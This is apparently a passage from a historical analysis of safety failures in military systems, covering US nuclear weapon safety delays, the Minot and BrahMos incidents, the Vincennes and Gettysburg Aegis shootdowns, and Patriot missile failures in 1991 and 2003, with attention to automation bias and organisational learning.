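| Hazard or remedy | Known or available | Action | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs inadequately safe for airborne alert | 1961 | Flights end, 1968 | 7 |
| Strong-link design | 1972 | First weapon fielded, 1977 | 5 |
| Strong-link design | 1972 | In 52% of the stockpile, 1990 | 18 |
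| Safety improvements for existing weapons | 1973 | Modifications begin, 1984 | 11 |
| Fire or impact involving SRAM-A missiles on alert bombers | 1974 | Missiles taken off alert, 1990 | 16 |
| Insensitive explosive | 1979 | In 25% of the stockpile, 1990 | 11 |

The delay was partly technical, since nuclear artillery shells, for instance, had little room for the bulkier explosive. It was also partly financial, because the improvement programme gave priority to building new weapons. Sandia's engineers also met plain resistance. Schlosser portrays one of them, Robert Peurifoy, as the most persistent advocate of the new devices. In 1974 Sandia's vice president, Glenn Fowler, signed a letter warning that seven air-delivered weapon systems needed refitting or retirement.

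William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, described what followed in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). He called the government's response "mostly delaying actions", according to the National Security Archive's 2022 summary. Sandia's staff began displaying a board of components ruined by fire and crushing. Some defence officials saw this as an attack on their management and grew so angry that, according to Stevens, "their comments defied reason". Air Force officers had earlier taken offence when Sandia called a protective device a "goofproofer", replying that they had no "goof off" personnel.

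Sandia reviewed the older weapons in the mid-1970s and found that nobody could calculate how unsafe they were in an accident. Senior officials reasoned that because none had detonated by accident, they could commission more studies and wait for better weapons. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but the four weapons Sandia considered most urgent were still a concern in 1986.

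The SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers, was the worst case. The Drell panel feared a fire during drills in which bomber crews started their engines. Crews also started them in real alerts, including twice in one week during the false warnings of June 1980. Officials evaded questions about the missile until Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* exposed the problem. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney took the missile off alert in June 1990. By contrast, the government promptly modified some nuclear artillery shells, and the panel praised its handling of that case.

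The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* concluded in the mid-1990s that retiring weapons after the Cold War had done much to resolve the panel's concerns. But the oldest weapons still had no coded strong links in 1998.

### Can such organisations learn?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the theories of normal accidents and high reliability against the history of US nuclear weapons, and largely favoured the more pessimistic theory, normal accidents. An organisation learns from accidents only if honest accounts of them reach people who are willing to act. Sagan argued that several things prevent this. Secrecy keeps accounts from outsiders and from other parts of the same organisation. Leaders prefer to blame operators, because a design fault would reflect badly on the leaders themselves. Field units have reasons to report selectively, and a service that values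 readiness has an interest in believing its weapons are safe.

Much of the record supports Sagan. Carlson had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services in 1959. After Goldsboro, newspapers reported that both bombs were safe, but two years later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a closed meeting that "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. Stevens wrote a version of the history for wide circulation among weapons specialists, but the Department of Energy classified it as secret. Some information did circulate, however. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, an internal list from the late 1960s, went to commanders with nuclear duties and was updated quarterly.

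The main reply to Sagan is that no accident has ever caused a nuclear detonation. The Department of Defense found that none of its 32 accidents had led to "even a partial inadvertent" nuclear detonation. The Drell panel added that no accident had spread plutonium since airborne alert flights ended in 1968, which is good evidence that stopping them worked.

The record is much weaker as proof that the weapons were safe. If every accident had a 9 percent chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would still be a 5 percent chance of getting through 32 of them without one. Some of those accidents also involved bombs with no nuclear capsule inside. A larger count helps only a little. According to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, a study in the 1970s found that at least 1,200 US weapons had been in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Even if all 1,200 had been real tests of weapon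 safety, the same reasoning would rule out only risks above about 1 in 400, which is far above Walske's 1 in a million. The Drell panel called the system "successful—and lucky".

Sagan's account needs one amendment, because Sandia's engineers did learn from the accidents and had a sound remedy within about a decade of Goldsboro. Secrecy and organisational interests did more to block the use of that remedy than its development.

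### Minot in 2007 and BrahMos in 2022

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Barksdale in Louisiana the next day, where they sat unguarded for hours. Automation played no part in the error. The procedures required several teams to check the missiles, but a team that relies on the previous team's check adds no protection, just as a backup switch adds none if it fails whenever the others do.

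The failure at Minot was one of custody, even though nothing exploded. Sagan's prediction about blame fits this case poorly. The Air Force punished airmen and their commanders, but in 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates also removed the service's civilian and military heads, partly because of the flight. The Air Force had announced its main findings within two months of the flight.

India's handling of its own accident fits Sagan's account better. On 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, but Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, had to decide how to interpret the launch. The Indian defence ministry first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, an air force inquiry blamed three officers for departing from standard procedure, and the government dismissed them.

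The officers may well have made the mistakes, but India has not published the full inquiry, so outsiders cannot judge why one crew's errors were enough to launch a missile or whether anyone has changed the launcher since. According to the official account, the launch was a near miss caused by people. Calling it a failure of automation would require evidence that a safeguard in the launcher malfunctioned.

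## Two mistaken shootdowns by Aegis cruisers: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Two US Navy cruisers with the Aegis combat system have shot down aircraft by mistake. On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second one. The captain of a warship may have less than a minute to judge whether an approaching aircraft is about to attack, and can fire at once. The officers who dismissed false missile warnings had several minutes and could compare two kinds of sensor.

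### What Aegis does and what the crew decides

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. The radar detects aircraft and ships, and the computers turn its echoes into tracks, each with a number, position, course and speed, plus an altitude for aircraft. Aegis exchanges these tracks with other ships and aircraft over a data link. It also handles identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the ship sends a radio query and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, so a Mode II reply is evidence that an aircraft is military. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, so a reply in that mode does little to distinguish them.

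The crew decides what each track is and whether to shoot at it. According to Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report on the Vincennes shootdown, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), only the captain and one other officer could authorise firing. After authorisation, once operators had pressed the right buttons in the right order, Aegis launched the missiles, directed the radar beams that guided them and assessed whether they had destroyed the target. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report and pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking.

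### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate Stark by mistake in May 1987, and commanders had since told captains they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the air force, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

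On the morning of 3 July, Vincennes, under Captain Will Rogers, was firing at Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship's computers recorded the airliner's track and the buttons crew members pressed at many of the consoles. Fogarty could therefore check what people remembered against the data Aegis had held.

| Iranian time | Recorded distance (nautical miles) and altitude | Events |
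|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Radar detects the airliner. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for anything coming from Iran. |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor looks for the flight in an airline schedule and does not find it. |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Vincennes sends its first radio warning, on a military frequency. |
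| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14. One of the ship's two main guns jams. |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Vincennes tells the regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge this. |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers lets the 20-mile mark pass without firing. |
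| 10:23 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | An operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending. |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key. |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship. |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits. |

The F-14 report came from a console that sent IFF queries to one chosen area. When an operator selected a track, the marker on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the queried area stayed in place until the operator moved it by hand. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the console was still querying Bandar Abbas after the airliner had left. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far along the surface. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the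 Mode II code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The main Aegis computers, which matched each reply to a track, recorded only Mode III replies from the airliner. After the F-14 report, another operator queried the airliner again and also got only a Mode III reply, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

The schedule check failed for ordinary reasons. Flight 655 was due to leave at 9:50 but took off 27 minutes late. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, adds that the control room was dark and the crew had to allow for different time zones.

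The altitude error is harder to explain. Until about 10:23:45, Rogers received correct altitudes. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the senior officers, began calling out at almost every mile that the aircraft was descending, but the tapes show that it climbed until the missiles hit it. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which also appeared in the ship's first detailed message about the engagement. Fogarty found that the airliner passed through this altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Some of the crew had apparently confused what they saw before firing with what they saw afterwards.

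Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four minutes but had less than one minute to decide. The ship's missiles became less effective inside 10 miles, and the aircraft had not answered any warning. Its pilot may never have heard one, because he was busy talking to air traffic controllers. Vincennes could not easily call him on the controllers' frequencies, since it had only one suitable radio and resetting it could take an hour. The warnings addressed an "unidentified aircraft" on a given course, and Fogarty judged them too vague for pilots to know which aircraft was meant.

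### Stress, displays or track numbers

Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's reports differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking, and by the end was reportedly shouting that the aircraft was descending. The air-defence officer beside Rogers passed these reports on as fact, without looking at the correct altitude on his own console.

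The tapes support part of this explanation. They show a crew struggling with its equipment, though they cannot show what anyone was thinking. The inexperienced officer coordinating the ship's air defence kept pressing buttons in the wrong order, and a colleague asked Aegis for a guidance beam more than twenty times before the system accepted the request. In the official view, nobody was culpable. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly over a battle. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. In that sense the accident was the reverse of automation bias, because the crew trusted one another's reports over correct data from the machine.

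Criticism of the displays began in the same official papers. Four large screens showed Rogers and his senior officers where each track was, but could not show its altitude. An officer had to find that on a small read-out, where it was one of about a dozen numbers and nothing indicated whether it was rising or falling. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on them, and an IFF query area that would follow the selected aircraft. Both men wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, but their recommendations imply that part of the design was poor. The tapes support this criticism most clearly on IFF, where the design explains step by step how a correct reply from one aircraft was wrongly taken as evidence about another.

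Rogers later offered a different explanation for the descent reports, based on track numbers. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis that drew on interviews with Rogers, sets it out as follows:

1. Vincennes gave the airliner track number 4474, while the nearby frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131.
2. Aegis recognised that both numbers referred to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474, without alerting the operators.
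3. A British warship then reported a US Navy attack aircraft more than 100 miles away as 4474.
4. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. Someone typed in the old number and read out the data for the Navy aircraft, which was fast and descending.

Cox gives this sequence as fact. The tapes confirm that the number changed and that another aircraft then took over the old one. They also show that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22. The operator would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. To test whether this reading belonged with the airliner's, Dotterway plotted altitude against distance. The correlation was -0.293 with the reading and -0.997 without it, where -1 would mean a perfectly steady climb towards the ship. This is good evidence that the operator was looking at another aircraft, but not that anyone told Rogers about the reading. The tapes did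 not record what happened at Rogers's console.

The timing also fits this theory poorly. Fogarty dated the first false reports of descent to at least 45 seconds after the operator looked at 4474, and a single five-second look cannot explain why the coordinator repeated them mile after mile. However, some of the crew remembered a descent starting at 20 miles or more, and two remembered a speed of 445 or 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded about 385. The mix-up may therefore have contributed. Fogarty ruled out a confusion of tracks because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out Rogers's explanation, which concerns the reuse of 4474.

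Other critics blame Rogers's aggressiveness more than the equipment. Vincennes had followed the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after one of them fired near its helicopter. One of these critics is David Carlson, who commanded Sides and doubted that the aircraft was a fighter, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*. Carlson had concluded from the aircraft's steady climb and lack of radar emissions that it was no threat. But Cox writes that Carlson did not tell Vincennes, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than he had. His silence makes a clearer case for calling this an automation accident than the Vincennes crew's errors do, because he was relying on an automated system aboard another ship.

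### Gettysburg fires on its own side

In December 2024, Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group. The group was in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. On the evening of 21 December, the strike group attacked targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

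As the Truman's aircraft returned to land, Gettysburg fired at two of them about a minute apart. The first crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile ran out of fuel and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

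The jets appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Link 16 and IFF should have shown that the jets were friendly. Link 16, the data link that shared the positions of ships and aircraft, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. IFF had several intermittent faults, including out-of-date replies on the display. TWZ reports that the sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working.

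This ignorance mattered because a missing IFF reply is weaker evidence of a missile when the equipment is unreliable. Suppose that four in five unidentified objects approaching the carrier are returning jets and the rest are missiles, which never reply. If working IFF fails to identify 1 jet in 100, an object that does not reply has a 96 percent chance of being a missile. If faulty IFF fails to identify half of the jets, the chance falls to 33 percent. A crew unaware of the fault would still put the chance at 96 percent.

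Other safeguards were also weak that night. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had radar problems. Some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning the attack on Yemen. The combination resembles the accidents that Perrow predicted, in which small faults coincide, except that people aboard had known about the most important faults for weeks.

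The error also continued after there was evidence of it. According to Air Force Times, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and training. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers, and that since the shootdown the Navy had spent over $55 million fixing faults in Aegis. But U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training,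 backup and cohesion, and does not mention IFF or Link 16.

### What changed in 36 years

| Question | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the automation do? | It tracked the airliner correctly, but an IFF console displayed another aircraft's reply. | It tracked friendly jets but displayed them as unknown. |
| Who had approved it for use? | The Navy, which rated the ship fully ready although an early departure had made it miss two regional exercises. | The Navy, which sent the ship into combat with known faults. |
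| Could anyone have stopped it? | Yes. The air-defence officer had the correct altitude on his console, and Carlson doubted the threat. | Yes. The watch team could have distrusted IFF if someone had told them of the faults, and a prompt cease-fire might have spared the second jet the risk. |
| How soon did someone fix the fault everywhere? | Fogarty recommended changes to the displays within four weeks. | The Navy was still correcting software a year later. |
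| What did the investigators publish? | A detailed timeline, in a report approved within seven weeks. The public version at first omitted that the ship had been in Iranian waters. | A redacted report after almost a year, without names or disciplinary outcomes. |

The Navy was quicker to admit its mistake in 2024 than in 1988. In 1988 Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14, and Crowe told the press that the ship had been in international waters, which he later acknowledged was wrong. Janes reported that in 2024 the US command for the region announced the friendly fire soon after it happened. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision more harshly than Fogarty had judged Rogers's, although the 2024 shootdown killed nobody. Nothing published about Gettysburg suggests that its crew misread an altitude or queried the wrong area with IFF, so the Navy may have dealt with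 those faults.

The Navy was less open about what happened to the people responsible. In 1988 Fogarty recommended no discipline, his superiors agreed, and Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. Gettysburg got a new captain in January 2025, but a senior officer told reporters that he did not feel obliged to publish the disciplinary results. Some information came out anyway, because a third party had posted the jet crew's account on social media. According to Air Force Times, the investigators' explanation was that the crew were upset that nobody seemed to be acting to prevent another such accident.

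Both crews also lacked practice in the conditions they faced. Fogarty had recommended that crews train in airspace crowded with civilian and hostile aircraft, where telling them apart is the main difficulty. Gettysburg's crew similarly had to tell returning jets from incoming missiles, and it had little recent practice with the carrier whose aircraft it had to recognise. After the 2024 shootdown, the Navy started 15 new training initiatives.

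The clearest lesson the Navy failed to apply is that doubts and corrections must reach whoever decides to fire. Carlson kept a correct assessment to himself, and the air-defence officer on Vincennes did not check the reports he passed on. On Gettysburg, calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored. The Navy lets the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck suspend flying, but neither accident suggests that missile crews had a similar habit. The Navy trains Aegis crews to expect equipment faults, which Kahn and colleagues counted among its advantages over the Army, but this training could not help a watch team who did not know which equipment was faulty. The strike group had left Gettysburg's repeated IFF failures essentially unaddressed, so neither the team that relied on IFF nor the engineers who could have repaired it across the fleet acted on them in time.

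## Patriot missile failures in 1991 and 2003

Two decades before Gettysburg's crew mistook returning jets for missiles, US Army crews made the same mistake with Patriot, a ground-based system that does much the same job as Aegis. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The opposite failure occurred in February 1991, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

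### How Patriot identifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers watch the screens. A battalion usually has six batteries and a command centre that coordinates them. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it by how it flies and by whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The soldiers see a symbol for the object's classification, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, so it threatens the battery itself.

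According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot crews can identify each object themselves or let the computer do it. Firing has a separate setting. In semi-automatic mode, a soldier decides whether to fire, while in automatic mode the computer fires unless a soldier stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Breaking Defense points out that almost everything on Safeguard's radar would have been hostile, and missing one warhead could have killed millions of people. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies, which Hawley worked on, found that the automatic mode handled ambiguous cases badly, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. The Army changed its mind because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people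 to work through every step. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991, and by 2002 Army guidance made it the default.

### Dhahran, 1991: a rounding error

The Army designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, where batteries would move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War they stayed in place and ran for days. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes how the system tracked a Scud:

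1. The radar searched its whole beam and detected an object that looked like a Scud.
2. From the object's speed and the time of the last detection, the computer predicted where it would appear next and drew a window, called a range gate, around that place.
3. The computer ignored everything outside the gate. If the object appeared inside, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it.

The prediction depended on a clock that counted time in whole tenths of a second. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction, 0.000110011..., just as one third is endless in decimals. The computer used 24-bit arithmetic, so it had to cut the fraction short. GAO's figures correspond to a stored value of 209,715/2,097,152, which is about 0.0000000954 less than one tenth. Multiplied by the 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, that difference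 produced an error of about 0.34 seconds.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second. At Mach 5, the speed GAO gives elsewhere, the shift at 100 hours would be about 575 metres. At either speed, that shift was five times the shift at 20 hours, when Patriot could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when a Scud arrived on 25 February. The radar was searching the wrong area, so the battery did not fire, and the missile hit an Army barracks.

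The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier. US commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their batteries, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February, the Army office in charge of Patriot's software received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The limit was 50 percent, and the shift grew in proportion to time, so a simple calculation would have shown that the system could run safely for at most 20 hours. Nobody did the calculation, because officials assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time.

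Army officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO attributes the delay to wartime transport, whereas *Machine Failing* says the Army gave the correction low priority. Both may be true, but the crew did not need new software to be safe. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so telling crews to restart every eight hours would have been enough.

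Dhahran was certainly a software failure, but it was less clearly an automation accident, because a working battery might also have missed. Joseph Cirincione, who investigated Patriot's Gulf War record for Congress, says in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that the best evidence supported two to four interceptions in 44 attempts. The Army rejected that conclusion for years. If Cirincione is right, Patriot would have had less than a 1 in 10 chance of saving the soldiers in the barracks even with correct software.

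### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

In the 2003 war, Patriot's main task was again to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the computers had misclassified one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, crews would have seen 41 false missiles and nine real ones.

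At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, shows how several weaknesses combined:

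- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad. The board thought the Army should have based them on the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, which the cockpit might not have displayed.
- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its only link to headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air.

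The computer had already counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a missile, so the crew gained no independent confirmation when they queried the aircraft and got no reply.

The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007) puts it at under ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The board's figure is probably more reliable, since the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The difference matters because the board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

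Breaking Defense says that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was shot down in 2003, but the Ministry of Defence describes a crew that chose to fire. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF transponder. The British board listed eight contributing factors, five of which concerned Patriot and the way the US Army used it.

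### An F-16 and an F/A-18

A day later, an American F-16 pilot near Najaf received a warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft. The pilot thought the radar was Iraqi and fired an anti-radiation missile at it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Associated Press. Patriot crews therefore had good reason to fear anti-radiation missiles, though a friendly aircraft fired this one.

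Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery, told CBS News that its computers had been displaying ballistic missiles that did not exist and labelling friendly aircraft as missiles. The computers usually corrected themselves. Once, a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes a history of the air war in which pilots dodged and made frantic radio calls to get Patriot radars to stop tracking them.

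On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's explanation. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted its command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch.

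Hawley's 2017 account suggests that nobody meant to fire when the false missile appeared. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that someone could recheck the target before the computer fired. When the false missile appeared, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

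If Hawley is right, the Army had added a human check but left the automatic mode running, and the common description of this accident, in which an operator approves the computer's recommendation, is wrong on an important point. Hawley published this version 12 years after Central Command's, but had studied the investigators' classified reports. The sequence explains how an order to prepare could launch a missile. It also fits Scharre's argument that supervisors cannot take the right corrective action if they do not understand what the system is doing.

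The two accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command said that crews mistook the jet for a missile. According to Hawley, radio interference created a false missile on the radar, and the Patriot interceptor, which has its own seeker, flew towards it, found nothing and homed in on the nearest real object. Theodore Postol, who helped to reconstruct the Soviet false alarm of 1983, suggested in MIT Technology Review that neighbouring Patriot batteries had picked up one another's radar signals. The Army has not published enough data to settle the matter.

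If interference was the cause, the second battery's report was weak evidence that the missile was real. US missile-warning officers could compare satellites with radars, which respond to different signals, but the Patriot crews were comparing two radars of the same type that may have been interfering with each other. Scharre warns that automation makes such shared errors more likely, because identical machines can all make the same mistake, while people tend to make different ones. An Army report quoted by CBS News said that false missiles had appeared at "various Patriot locations throughout the theater".

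### Twenty years of warnings

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how such accidents had become almost inevitable. Vane was troubled by crews' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team reported that October.

Their first finding was "undisciplined automation." Patriot's designers had automated whatever they could and left the crew whatever the computer could not handle. Almost nobody had worked out what those remaining tasks were, whether people could perform them, or how to train people for them. Upgrades gradually made the problem worse. Over 25 years, soldiers went from operating the system to supervising a computer, but the Army's training and procedures barely changed.

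The second finding was that crews trusted the automation too much, as the Army had taught them to do. Training consisted largely of fixed drills, so crews who had mastered the routines believed they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Its own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

Hawley's team then reviewed assessments and test reports going back to the mid-1980s. Together with the Pentagon records that CBS News obtained, they show how much the Army could have known:

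| When | Warning |
|---|---|
| Before 1984 | Studies find the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. |
| 1991 | Crews report close calls with friendly aircraft in the Gulf War. |
| Early 1990s | Tests show "very high 'fratricide' levels", as a Pentagon report states in 1996. |
| 1992 | Hawley writes a paper warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode. |
| 1997, 2000 and 2002 | Crews have friendly-fire problems in exercises. In one, live missiles would have destroyed four F-16s. |

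Hawley predicted the accidents, so he may be inclined to see them as predictable, but the exercises are separate evidence. The Defense Science Board also reached a similar view of a different component, the encrypted IFF mode. It wrote that the mode had performed "very poorly", that many exercises had already revealed this, and that it was "puzzled" that nobody had made a lasting repair.

The warnings had little effect partly because testers often classified crews' errors as training problems that someone could fix later, and mostly nobody did. Hawley, one of the specialists responsible for assessing human performance, admits that they didn't raise the alarm either. The Army's rules also gave hardware faults priority over poor training. The programme's manager had to submit a plan to repair any faulty component that a test revealed, but evaluators could only report poor training to the commands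 responsible, which did not have to respond.

### After the accidents

The Air Force had operational control of the Patriot units. After the F/A-18 was lost, while the war was still going on, it barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented more mistakes, but ballistic missiles can arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

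Later changes were more practical. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from firing at a target until an operator agrees. It does the same job as putting the launchers on standby, without the same drawbacks. The Army also began teaching crews that the computer could be wrong and how to question it.

Training as a whole improved much less. In 2006 the Army tested software meant to correct the faults of 2003, but simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software mostly left out the human problems. Years later, the Pentagon's head of testing said that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. By 2017 training was still not much longer, and similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events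 did not follow the script.

Little of this was public at the time. The British summary appeared after 14 months. Central Command released its summary on the F/A-18 after 20 months and did not explain how the operators had confused a jet with a much faster missile. The US boards' reports and the full Defense Science Board report were classified. Central Command announced that it would punish nobody. According to Hawley, however, an Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not destroying the missile in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair because the officer had acted as the Army had taught.

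### Did the Navy do better?

The Army and Navy made different errors with similar equipment, which Kahn and colleagues attribute to training, staffing and doctrine. They describe the Army's practice as a "bias towards the system" and the Navy's as a "bias towards the human".

The accidents of 1988 and 2003 fit this account well. The Vincennes crew believed one another over correct data from Aegis, while the Patriot crews believed incorrect data from their computers. The services failed in different ways, but this does not show that either was safer. Kahn and colleagues themselves say that neither approach removes the risk.

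The evidence for the Navy's scepticism is weaker than it first appears. It comes largely from a 1991 training manual, written three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but it also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Patriot crew made the same assumption about the Tornado.

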